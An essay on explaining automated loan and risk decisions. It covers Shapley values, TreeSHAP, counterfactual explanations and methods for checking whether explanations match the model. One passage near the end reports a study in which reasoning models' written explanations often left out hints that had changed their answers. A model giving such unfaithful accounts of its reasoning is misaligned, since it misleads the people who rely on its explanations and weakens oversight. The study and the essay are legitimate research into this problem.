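Chen and colleagues use an example from biology to argue for keeping correlations. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000, and the ranking that kept correlations recovered more of the 40. A biologist in this situation wants to learn about the genes rather than about one particular model. They also suggest that crediting unused inputs can help detect a model that relies on proxies for a sensitive trait, although they concede that simpler correlation checks would do this too. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third approach, which follows an input's effects through the other inputs it influences, but this requires causal knowledge about borrowers that a bank may not have.

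American lenders have to list the factors the model used in a refusal letter. Conditional Shapley values, which preserve the correlations between inputs, seem a poor fit for this because they can rank an input the model ignored first. Researchers haven't agreed on which version to use, however. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard.

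### TreeSHAP

Many credit models are sums of decision trees. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017) introduced TreeSHAP, a much faster method for these models. It tracks what proportion of all input sets would reach each leaf of a tree, so it doesn't have to go through the sets one by one. Its running time grows with the number of trees times the number of leaves times the square of the depth. TreeSHAP doesn't sample sets, and its developers call it exact, but it is exact for a particular v, and the software offers two choices of v.

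The original variant is path-dependent. When a tree splits on an input outside the set, TreeSHAP follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that went down it. Lundberg's group meant this to approximate the correlation-keeping values. In *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) proved that it matches neither kind of Shapley value in general, even with unlimited data. They built two trees that gave identical outputs for every case but split first on different inputs. For at least 27% of the data points, the input that path-dependent TreeSHAP ranked highest differed between the two trees. The example is artificial, but the trees were almost equally good by the usual training criteria, so a near-tie during training could determine which reason a person was given.

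The interventional variant uses a background dataset to break correlations, and it gives both trees the same explanation. Analysts can easily overlook which variant they are running. According to the SHAP documentation, since version 0.47 the default is interventional if the user supplies background data and path-dependent otherwise. Two analysts with the same model could therefore send the same applicant different reasons because one left out an optional argument. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) reports that the path-dependent variant is the most widely used in practice because it takes little compute.

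Readers can also mistake the units of the contributions. For classifiers built with XGBoost, a popular gradient-boosting library, TreeSHAP's standard setting explains the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of repayment. On that scale, the applicant's contributions against A = B = C = 0 would be about 0.72, 0.72 and 1.17, which are not percentage points of risk.

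### When the deciding input scores zero

Huang and Marques-Silva criticize SHAP on different grounds in a series of papers that began in 2023. They call an input relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of inputs whose values guarantee the prediction. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that exact Shapley values can assign zero to a relevant input, a nonzero value to an irrelevant one, or both at once.

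Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a small example in which the Shapley value is zero for the input that determines the output and nonzero for an irrelevant one. A model has two yes-or-no inputs. If the first is 1, the output is 1, whatever the second is. If the first is 0, the output is 1.5 when the second is 1 and −0.5 when it is 0. When both inputs are 1, the first alone fixes the output, so the second is irrelevant. With all four cases equally common, the average output is 0.75. Learning the first input's value raises the expected output by 0.25 if it is learned before the second, and lowers it by 0.25 if it is learned after. Its Shapley value is the average of these two changes, which is 0. The second input's Shapley value is 0.25.

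One possible defence of SHAP is that it measures something other than relevance. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reports this objection and replies that it is hard to see any meaning the numbers could have that would not mislead a decision-maker. The objection has some force, though, because SHAP explains why the output is 1 rather than the average of 0.75, and a second input of 1 does go with higher outputs on average. But a person who wants to know what settled her case would still be badly misled. How often this happens in real models is less clear. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such examples exist for yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs, but leaves their frequency to later research.

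The critics' diagnosis has changed. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) called the use of Shapley values for explanation "fundamentally flawed", whereas *The Explanation Game* (2025) keeps Shapley's formula and attributes the problem to the choice of v. The corrected scores set v(S) to 1 if fixing the inputs in S guarantees the prediction, and to 0 otherwise. In the two-input example, the deciding input then gets 1 and the other gets 0. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) proves that models whose predictions always agree also get the same corrected scores, a guarantee that path-dependent TreeSHAP lacks.

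For the refused applicant, only the three problems together guarantee a refusal, so each gets a score of 1/3. The equal scores are useful because they reflect that she would have got the loan if any one of the problems had been absent. But they no longer show that the missed payment raised her risk more than the short stay did.

For complicated models, checking every possible case takes too long, so nuSHAP, the software that computes these scores, checks only a sample, which can be the training data. This brings back the correlation problem. In the bank's records, everyone with an adviser visit and a short stay was refused, so nuSHAP would count the visit as part of a combination that guarantees refusal. The visit would get a score of 0.25, and the missed payment and the debt about 0.08 each, even though the model ignores the visit.

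Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five inputs under nuSHAP and SHAP on eleven datasets, using a measure of overlap that is 1 for identical rankings. The average overlap was below 0.45 on eight of the datasets, but it ranged from 0 on images of handwritten digits to 0.84 on the iris flower data, so their description of the result as "essentially no correlation" is too strong for the whole set. The low overlap shows that the choice of v matters in practice, but it can't show which ranking a person should get.

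### Slopes and saliency maps

Neural networks allow a shortcut, because software can compute how steeply the output changes with each input. Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, moves in a straight line from a baseline to the actual case and averages the slope for each input along the way. It then multiplies that average by the distance the input moved:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

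Here x is the case, x′ is the baseline and α runs from 0 to 1 along the line between them. If the loan formula accepted fractions, integrated gradients would give 0.15, 0.15 and 0.20 against a baseline of A = B = C = 0, the same as the Shapley values. The two methods can also give different results. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at the point (5, 1), with a baseline of zero, Sundararajan and Najmi get 180 and 36 from integrated gradients and 170 and 46 from Shapley values. Ordinary tree models have no useful slopes, so integrated gradients cannot be applied to them.

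On images, these numbers become a saliency map, a picture that highlights the pixels with the most influence on the output. The map also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is an all-black image, a black pixel scores zero because it matches the baseline, even if a dark patch decided the prediction. Rudin objects that a map shows which parts of the image the network used but not how it used them. In her example, a photograph of a husky, the maps explaining "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look nearly the same.

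## Stating what change would have altered the decision

A counterfactual explanation, such as "with low debt you would have got the loan", states what would have got the refused applicant her loan. She could read every number in a SHAP explanation and still not know this. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) argued that organisations should give people counterfactual statements after automated decisions, because a person can use one without understanding the model. They wanted the statements to help people understand a decision, contest it, and find out what to change before applying again. The EU's Court of Justice has since remarked that such a statement may suffice as an explanation.

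### Searching for the nearest case

Wachter and colleagues hold the model fixed and search among imaginary applicants for the one most like the real applicant who gets the other outcome. They look for the x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model, x is the real case, y′ is the score the person wanted, and d is a distance. The first term penalises missing y′, and the second penalises moving far from x. The software solves this repeatedly, raising λ each time, until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

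For the distance, they suggest

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of input k, which is the typical gap between a person's value and the median. Dividing by it makes a change count for less if people already differ a lot on that input. Adding up absolute differences also tends to leave most inputs unchanged. This property, called sparsity, keeps the statement short enough to put in a letter.

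The choice of distance matters a great deal. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. They then asked what would have given each student an average prediction. The answers for one student were:

| Distance | Grade average | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| The student's actual values | 2.7 | 18.3 |
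| Squared differences | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared differences, adjusted for each input's spread | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Absolute differences divided by MAD | 2.7 | 34.9 |

The network is the same in every row. The search returned a grade average of 8.4, which is impossible on the usual four-point scale, because grade averages span a narrower range than exam scores, so a large change in grade average counted as a small one.

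The search must also exclude changes that aren't feasible. Wachter and colleagues at first let race vary freely and got values such as 0.3 and −0.4 for an input that could only be 0 or 1, so they had to restrict it to those two values. Later methods also rule out changes to traits such as age, and many require the imaginary applicant to resemble people in the data.

### Three answers to one refusal

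The applicant in the loan example has a risk of 0.60, and the bank refuses at 0.50.

| Single change | New risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| No recent missed payment (A = 0) | 0.30 | lend |
| Low debt (B = 0) | 0.30 | lend |
| Two years or more at the address (C = 0) | 0.40 | lend |

All three answers are true and equally short. The distance formula can't rank them, because it divides by each input's MAD, which is zero for a yes-or-no input unless exactly half the borrowers answer yes. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026) uses the standard deviation in such cases. Suppose 10% of the bank's borrowers have a recent missed payment, 20% have high debt and 40% have a short stay at their address. The three distances are then about 3.3, 2.5 and 2.0, so the bank tells the applicant about her short stay. It has the smallest distance only because it is the most common of the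 three problems, which has little to do with how easily she could change it.

So whoever writes the explanation chooses the answer, either directly or by choosing a distance measure. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a lender who tells a woman he has turned down that she needed 10,000 euros more income and two more years of work. That was true, but the model would also have accepted her if she had been a man. The lender had said he preferred explanations with fewer changes, but he broke that rule to keep gender out of the letter.

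An auditor would struggle to detect a provider who withholds certain explanations. Hinns and colleagues simulated a provider who claimed only to minimise the number of changes, but who also avoided any explanation that changed sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor with the provider's code and random seeds found no sign of this in ten cases, and found it in only eight of a hundred. When the seeds varied, the restricted search produced shorter explanations on average than the unrestricted one in 25 of 100 comparisons, so average length is a poor test for tampering. Hinns and colleagues recommend fixing the procedure in advance, which seems right to me because an audit can uncover so little afterwards.

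Real models allow far more than three counterfactuals. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) notes that the number may grow exponentially with the number of inputs, and *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) shows that different algorithms can give widely different counterfactuals for the same refused credit applicant.

### What the statement leaves out

Unlike LIME's coefficients, a counterfactual needs no surrogate, because anyone with access to the model can check it by running the altered case. This check matters because a search can return counterfactuals that fail. In *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs* (2026), those from Wachter's search changed the decision only 84.6% of the time.

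Once checked, the statement is true of the model, but it covers only two of the eight rows in the loan table, the applicant's own and the altered one. "With low debt you would have got the loan" would also be true of a model that refuses everyone with high debt and ignores everything else. The applicant wouldn't learn that the bank used her address history, or that her debt mattered only because she had also missed a payment.

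This gap matters most in discrimination cases. Wachter and colleagues point out that if the nearest counterfactual changes someone's race, the decision depended on race, but a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race had no effect. Their search changed race for the black law students but never for the white ones, although the same network scored them all.

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) contrasts counterfactuals with the reasons American lenders must give, which have to include all the principal factors. Someone looking for the easiest change may leave out those factors, especially if nobody can change them. A letter that mentioned only the applicant's debt would be good advice, but I doubt it would be an adequate list of reasons.

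### The smallest change for whom?

Rudin objects that the useful counterfactual is the one easiest for the applicant to act on, and the lender doesn't know which that is. One person could more easily cut her debt by $5,000 and raise her savings by half, while another could more easily find a job paying $500 more a week. Applicants may also misjudge how hard a change will be, and discover halfway through that a raise is harder to get than they thought. The lender can't determine the easiest change from its data either. Barocas and colleagues note that a year in the job might be equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's records and $10,000 in a competitor's, so the two would advise the same person differently.

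*Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people prefer the nearest change that would have reversed a decision, using imaginary loan refusals. In a pilot, 20 people chose between the nearest change and one the researchers guessed would take less effort. They picked the nearest about 64% of the time, so distance predicted their choices better than the researchers' guesses did. In the main study, the researchers first used 25 choices to estimate how hard each of 41 participants found different changes. When participants then chose between the nearest change and the one estimated to be easiest for them, they picked the easiest 80.2% of the time. Many also had firm limits. One would not consider raising their income by more than 20%, because that would mean changing jobs.

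The applications were hypothetical and the researchers recruited partly through student mailing lists, so the exact percentages may not carry over to real borrowers. But the study supports Rudin's objection and suggests that letting applicants state their own limits before the search starts would be a simple partial remedy. Barocas and colleagues worry that personal advice would require lenders to learn about people's health, families and plans, though a lender that asks only for limits needs to know much less.

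### Changing one fact in a real life

A counterfactual changes some inputs and holds the rest fixed, but people often can't change one without changing another. Barocas and colleagues describe a man whose lender tells him to earn more. If he changes jobs to do so, his length of employment falls, and a model that uses both inputs may refuse him again. If he waits for a raise, his length of employment grows, and he needs less extra income than the lender said. In the loan example, the applicant's missed payment may no longer count as recent by the time she has been at her address for two years.

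The model also doesn't account for the rest of a person's circumstances. Someone who needs a new job for its health insurance shouldn't stay in the old one just to get a loan. Rudin makes a related complaint about COMPAS, which doesn't consider how serious the current crime is, so no counterfactual computed from its score could mention it. Even correct advice can fail if the person overshoots the suggested change. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that favours people with two to four years in a job but not those with five. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) includes work that addresses near misses by computing a region of acceptable values instead of a single point.

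Wachter and colleagues ignored these connections on purpose. They wanted people to be able to check their records for mistakes, and correcting a wrongly recorded missed payment changes nothing else about the applicant. I think this answers the objection for someone contesting a refusal, but not for someone planning how to spend the next year. For the second case, *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) describes a shift from nearest counterfactuals to the least-effort actions that would cause the needed changes. Like causal Shapley values, this approach requires causal knowledge about borrowers.

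Another reply is to offer several answers and let the applicant choose. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced a method called DiCE that searches for k counterfactuals together. It minimises

average prediction loss + λ₁ · average distance − λ₂ · diversity

The loss is small when the counterfactuals get the wanted outcome, and the last term lowers it further the more they differ from one another. *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* (2026) replaced repeated searches with a probability distribution over favourable alternatives. The software draws samples from this distribution and discards any that fail to change the decision or violate assumed causal relations. This method found at least one usable alternative for every case tested.

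Lenders may dislike this because a long enough list of alternatives reveals the model, as Barocas and colleagues warn. If having fewer problems never hurts anyone, the loan applicant needs only three alternatives to learn the bank's whole decision rule, though not its formula for risk. Together, the three single changes show that the bank refuses only people with all three problems.

### When the model changes before she reapplies

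Following advice takes time, and a lender may retrain its model before the applicant has finished. Suppose the bank lowers its refusal threshold from 0.50 to 0.35 in the meantime. If she has paid down her debt, her risk is 0.30 and she gets the loan. If she has only waited to reach two years at her address, her risk is 0.40 and the bank refuses her again. Both pieces of advice were true when she received them, but paying down the debt would take her further below the original threshold.

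Methods for durable advice look for that kind of margin. Kostrzewa and Zięba compared six of them with two ordinary methods on four datasets, under eight kinds of model change. One durable method was designed for small changes to a neural network's weights, and on breast cancer data 94% of its counterfactuals stayed valid under such changes. Only 11% stayed valid when the researchers retrained the network from a different random start. The drop was much smaller on home-equity credit data, where an average of 94.7% of the method's counterfactuals stayed valid across all eight kinds of change.

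The most durable method, RobX, moves the advice towards a real person whom the model accepts by a wide margin. At least 99.4% of its counterfactuals survived in every test, but they required larger changes to the input. A stricter setting raised the average distance on the credit data from 0.959 to 1.367 with no real gain in durability. None of the eight model changes tested resembled the effects of a recession, so a lender shouldn't promise applicants a 99.4% survival rate.

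The advice can also change the data used to retrain the model. If many borrowers follow it without becoming more likely to repay, the retrained model may no longer count the change in their favor. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) therefore proposes that anyone whose change qualified them under the old model should also qualify under a model retrained on people who followed the advice, however many did.

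Durability can also cost some groups more than others. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, found across dozens of datasets that more durable advice tends to push people towards the behaviour of the majority. It also tends to widen the gap between groups in how much refused people must change. They propose that the lender share the work by training several comparably good models and deploying one that honours its past advice. If a piece of advice has probability p of surviving under a randomly chosen new model, the chance that at least one of k such models honours it is

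1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.5, the chance is 87.5% for three models and 99.9% for ten. But this is the chance for one person, and the bank has to use the same model for everyone. In the experiments, choosing the best of 10 or 100 models helped most where about half the advice would have remained valid anyway, but some people's advice still failed.

According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues proposed a blunter solution, that the law should treat the counterfactual as a promise. The bank would have to lend to anyone who made the stated change, whatever its new model predicted. This would protect the applicant completely, but the bank would have to make some loans it now thinks too risky. It would also give the bank a reason to recommend only changes that leave plenty of margin.

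## Checking whether an explanation matches the model

Checking a counterfactual takes one run of the model. Checking a list of weighted reasons takes more work, because each weight summarises the model's behaviour over many cases. The simplest checks need only the model's outputs, but the last one below needs its internal parameters, which an outsider may not have.

### Agreement on fresh cases near the decision

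LIME's surrogate makes predictions of its own, so a checker can make new altered copies of the case, run both models on them and compare the results. The copies have to be new because a surrogate may fit the ones it was trained on too closely. For a model f and a surrogate g, a common measure is the average squared gap:

D(g) = average of (g(x) − f(x))²

A small gap may mean little, since even a constant guess does well if the model's output barely varies. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, therefore compares the surrogate with a simple reference predictor r:

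Target-model skill = 1 − D(g) / D(r)

A skill of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the surrogate does no better than the reference, and a negative value means it does worse.

Burger trained a small neural network on artificial data with two inputs and picked 50 points where the network's predicted probability was between 0.49 and 0.51. For each point, Burger fitted a surrogate to 3,000 altered copies and tested it on 4,500 new ones. Burger compared the surrogate with a baseline that always predicted the network's average output on the 3,000 copies used for fitting.

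| Distance from the case | Share of test copies | Average squared gap | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.580 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.795 |
| All copies | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.742 |

The overall skill of 0.742 mostly reflects copies far from the case. At the 50 points themselves, the surrogate's probability was off by 0.19 on average, which could easily turn a predicted refusal into an acceptance. Burger tested only borderline cases, so the problem may be milder for clear ones.

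A surrogate can match the model well near one case and badly elsewhere. In the loan example, the narrow LIME surrogate has a skill of 1.00 on the applicant's own case and the three cases one change away, but only 0.16 over all eight rows (the reference here is the average risk, 0.275). The surrogate that weights all rows equally scores 0.82 on those four cases and 0.79 over all eight rows. A reported skill or fidelity score therefore needs to come with the region it covers.

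The test copies should also be cases that could exist. When Burger added random noise to five numerical inputs from American census records, about 73% of the copies broke physical constraints, mostly because they had negative capital gains or losses. Resampling from the 150 nearest real records produced no violations.

Even good agreement near the case doesn't determine which reasons are right. Burger also explained a random forest's predictions for 250 people in the census data, fitting LIME's surrogate to several versions of each person's neighbourhood. Shuffling every column of the neighbourhood changed the top-ranked input for 20.4% of people. But the average squared gap between the surrogate and the forest on nearby real people barely changed, from 0.00642 to 0.00656, so someone checking only agreement would have accepted both rankings.

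Rudin's more basic objection is that if a surrogate agrees with the model 90% of the time, 10% of its explanations are wrong, and a person who can't tell which ones has no reason to trust any of them. This objection is most convincing for people who have only the explanation. Someone who can query the model can check whether the surrogate agrees with it on a particular case, though the two may agree for different reasons.

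### What ProPublica's COMPAS model could show

Rudin's main example of an explanation that agrees with a model for different reasons is ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, the secret risk score. According to *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the reporters obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and matched them to criminal records. They then fitted a logistic regression to data on 6,172 defendants to predict whether COMPAS had rated each person medium or high risk rather than low. The regression's inputs were race, sex, age in three bands, number of prior offences, the seriousness of the charge, and whether the person reoffended within two years.

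The coefficient for black defendants was 0.477, which multiplies the odds of a higher score by about 1.6. For a man aged 25 to 45 with no prior offences who faced a felony charge and did not reoffend, the regression gives a chance of a higher score of about 18% if he is white and 26% if he is black. This is the 45% increase ProPublica reported.

Rudin objects to reading this as a fact about the formula, partly because COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. A regression with the wrong shape can attribute to race an effect that comes from another input, such as age. The regression puts a man of 26 and a man of 44 in the same age band. If COMPAS gives the younger man a higher score, and black defendants in that band are younger on average, the regression will find a race effect even if the COMPAS formula contains none.

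But ProPublica did not say that race was an input. Its original article reported that race was not among the 137 questions behind the scores, and that Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, would not disclose the specific calculations. The 45% figure is a claim about outputs, the scores people received. A regression can support that claim, although the crude age bands make the evidence weaker.

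ProPublica's best-known finding didn't depend on a surrogate. Among people who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS gave a medium or high score to 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it rated 48% of white defendants low risk, compared with 28% of black defendants. Northpointe answered that its scores predicted reoffending accurately regardless of race. ProPublica's own counts give this some support, since 63% of the black defendants with higher scores reoffended and 59% of the white ones did. *Reprogramming Fairness* (Humerick, 2020) concludes that both sides were right, because COMPAS was fair by one measure and discriminatory by another.

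So the two sides were partly arguing about different things. The error rates matter whether or not the formula contains race, but a defendant can't learn from them or from the regression which inputs produced his score. Rudin suggests calling models like ProPublica's regression "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations, which would have made that limit clearer.

### Removing the inputs it names

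If an explanation identifies the right inputs, removing them should change the model's output more than removing others would. For a single decision, a checker can test this by editing the record. LIME with equal weights fails this test as a guide to single changes for the loan applicant. It ranks her short stay first, but removing the missed payment lowers her predicted risk more.

But removing inputs one at a time can miss reasons for a decision. If a bank refused anyone with a missed payment or high debt, it would still refuse an applicant with both if only one were removed. The checker would have to remove both at once to see that they mattered.

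Images are harder to edit, because a picture with most of its pixels greyed out looks very different from the model's training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they greyed out a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the accuracy of a trained network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information had therefore survived, and the first network's accuracy fell mainly because it had not been trained on such pictures.

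They therefore proposed remove-and-retrain (ROAR), which greys out the pixels an explanation ranks highest in every training and test picture, trains a new network from scratch, and measures how far accuracy falls. They tested 18 explanation methods on three image collections, training five networks for each setting. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a gradient method that discards negative signals) all did worse than picking pixels at random. Averaging the maps from 15 noisy copies of a picture did not fix this, but squaring the maps before averaging them (SmoothGrad-Squared) and taking their variance (VarGrad) both did far better than random.

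That ranking now looks less secure. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) showed that an explanation can get a better ROAR score because of the shape of the area removed. On a collection of bird photographs, a retrained network was 71% accurate after losing a random half of the pixels, but only 28% accurate after losing one random rectangle of the same area, even though neither removal used any information about the model.

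Song and colleagues then blurred the maps from various explanation methods. Blurring cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the score on ROAD, a later variant designed to fix ROAR's flaws, in 78 of 81. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two winning methods seemed to remove whole objects while the others removed scattered pixels, so part of the winners' advantage may have come from the shape of the regions they removed.

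Retraining also changes the model being tested. Suppose a bank's model relies on adviser visits, and its data record a visit exactly when a customer has both a missed payment and high debt. If the checker removes the visits and retrains, the new model can use the payment and the debt instead and lose no accuracy. The visits would then seem unimportant, although the original model relied on them. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest removing more and more inputs until accuracy drops sharply.

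On tabular data, ROAR may not distinguish between explanation methods. In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) applied it to five methods on credit-card default data, removing up to half of the inputs. The retrained models' average accuracy was roughly 75% to 77%, regardless of which method was used to select the inputs. This version of the test also ranks inputs by their average importance across everyone in the data, so even a clear result would be weak evidence about why the model reached its decision on one applicant.

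### Trying the method on a model with a known answer

Researchers can also test an explanation method on a model whose workings are already known. Some benchmarks do this, but each needs a definition of the correct explanation, and that definition can favour some methods over others.

*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) includes logistic regressions trained on real data and uses their coefficients as the correct explanations. On a dataset of home-equity credit applications, plain gradients correctly identified 100% of the top inputs, LIME 91%, SHAP 19.5% and random guessing 14.9%.

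SHAP's low score is probably mostly a result of comparing its explanations with the model's coefficients. In a linear model, an input's Shapley value is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the person's value and the baseline. An applicant with an average income therefore gets a contribution of zero for income, however large the coefficient is. SHAP can be right about her and still score badly against the coefficients. Gradients score well almost automatically, because the gradient of a logistic regression is proportional to its coefficients. A method that multiplies the gradient by the input's value scored only 0.205, about as low as SHAP.

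In benchmarks built on artificial data, the researcher knows the rule that generated the data, but the trained model may have learned a different one. Agarwal and colleagues describe labels that depend on inputs A and B, which are correlated with C and D. An accurate model might use C and D instead, and the benchmark would then penalize an explanation that correctly identified them. To avoid this, Agarwal and colleagues keep the inputs independent in their own artificial data.

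Katakam's 2026 benchmark tests whether LIME's good results on linear models carry over to other kinds of model. It uses three artificial datasets, each with 20 inputs, only five or six of which affect the outcome. The table gives the average rank correlation between each method's ranking of the inputs and the answer key, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Data | LIME | SHAP | Integrated gradients | Katakam's own method |
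|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.696 | 0.642 | 0.559 | 0.707 |
| Nonlinear | 0.358 | 0.511 | 0.403 | 0.516 |
| With interactions | 0.230 | 0.466 | 0.432 | 0.534 |

LIME falls from second place to last when inputs interact, as the loan example suggests it would. On the dataset with interacting inputs, LIME gave 63% of its total weight to inputs that had no effect on the outcome, and SHAP gave 50%. These shares may exaggerate the errors. The networks fitted their training data perfectly but got only 84% of new cases right, so they had probably memorised some noise in the labels. If so, they may actually have used some of the irrelevant inputs.

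Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, avoid that problem by measuring true importance on the trained model itself. They change one part of the input and use the size of the resulting change in the output as that part's true importance. They tested nine explanation methods and scored each from 0 to 1 by how much its distribution of importance overlapped with the true one. On images no method scored above 0.38, and on time series the best score was 0.52.

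On tabular data, plain gradients scored 0.98, KernelSHAP 0.60 and LIME 0.56. But the test measured the effect of lowering each input by one hundredth of its range, and for so small a step that is nearly the same as a gradient. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that no method can be expected to do best on every task. The results also suggest that a method scores well when it measures the same thing as the reference answers it is compared with.

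A narrower known-answer test may be the most useful one for a lender. The lender could train a model similar to its own without address history, for example, then include address history when running the explanation tool. Any weight the tool gives to address history is an error, however the lender defines importance.

### Scrambling the model

An explanation that reflects the model should change when the model does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back towards the input. They also trained a new network to memorise the training pictures with shuffled labels. Each time, they compared the new saliency maps with those from the properly trained network.

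Plain gradients and GradCAM, which uses the network's last convolutional layer, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, and its maps barely changed even when every parameter was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without a trained model.

After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of a model's layers, the integrated gradients map of a bird still looked like the bird. But the signs of the map's values, which indicate whether a pixel counted for or against the label, were no longer related to those in the original map almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. A person looking at the map would probably not have noticed this change.

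*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reran the test on pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation, which had originally failed, now passed because its maps highlighted the object that mattered and looked different from a random network's maps. The original failure therefore depended partly on the pictures, many of which contained one obvious object that any method could outline.

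Researchers still use the test, though more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of an image network and found that the maps from one method, SplitLRP, barely changed, with a rank correlation of about 1.00. The paper treats the test as a complementary diagnostic because of its known shortcomings. Failing is good evidence that a method ignores the changed parameters, but passing shows much less, since a tool that turned the parameters into meaningless numbers would also pass.

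The same idea works on the loan model. Swapping the roles of the debt and the short stay changes the formula to 0.10 + 0.30·A·C + 0.20·B. The applicant's risk is still 0.60 and the bank still refuses her. But her largest Shapley value, measured against someone with none of the three problems, now belongs to the debt instead of the short stay. If a letter generator listed the same reasons in the same order for both models, its letters would reflect her application but not how the model scored it.

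### Convincing reasons, including those a language model writes

The guided backpropagation maps show why Jacovi and Goldberg separate plausibility from faithfulness. A map that outlines a bird seems to justify the label "bird", but it looks just as convincing when the network's weights are random.

The reasons a language model gives for its decisions can be just as plausible, but the removal test works on them too. Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess loan applications and draft the letters. The checker runs an application several times, because the answers can vary, then changes only how long the applicant has lived at their address and repeats the runs. If the decisions change, address history affected them, and a faithful letter should mention it.

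Anthropic researchers ran a test of this kind in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so the rates may be quite different for current ones. Planted hints are also unlike the ordinary facts in a loan file, which a model has less reason to leave out.

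In this test, an omission is stronger evidence than a mention. If changing the address history changed the decision but the letter leaves it out, the letter is incomplete. If the letter mentions it, the model may just be listing every unfavourable fact in the file. To find out, the checker can look at applications where changing the address history didn't affect the decision. If the letters for those applications cite address history just as often, the mention is weak evidence of what the model used.

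## Checking whether the explanation stays the same

A lender can run its explanation software twice on the same loan refusal and get two different lists of reasons. Comparing the lists is one of the easiest checks available, because the checker needs little knowledge of the model and doesn't need to know the correct explanation. Stability is how little an explanation changes when someone recomputes it or slightly alters the case. The reasons can also change because the lender switched explanation methods or retrained its model. A changed list means something different in each situation, so a checker should vary one thing at a time.

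### Running the same method again

LIME and KernelSHAP both draw random samples, so two runs on the same case can disagree. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) measures this as the average agreement over all pairs of R runs:

Consistency = [2 / (R(R − 1))] × Σ ρ(run a, run b)

Here ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two runs rank the inputs in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. In the loan example, LIME with equal weights ranks the short stay first and ties the missed payment with the debt. If sampling noise puts the payment second in one run and the debt second in the next, the correlation is 0.5. If each run's top two inputs were listed as reasons in a letter, the two letters would share only the short stay. Their Jaccard overlap, the number of inputs on both lists divided by the number on at least one, would be 1/3.

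In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) used SHAP and LIME to explain a random forest's predictions for 120 people in American census data. The median correlation between two runs was 0.997 for SHAP and 0.944 for LIME. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) ran each method 50 times on each of 50 cases from four datasets. On two of the datasets, SHAP's numbers were practically identical every time, which they attribute to the large number of samples.

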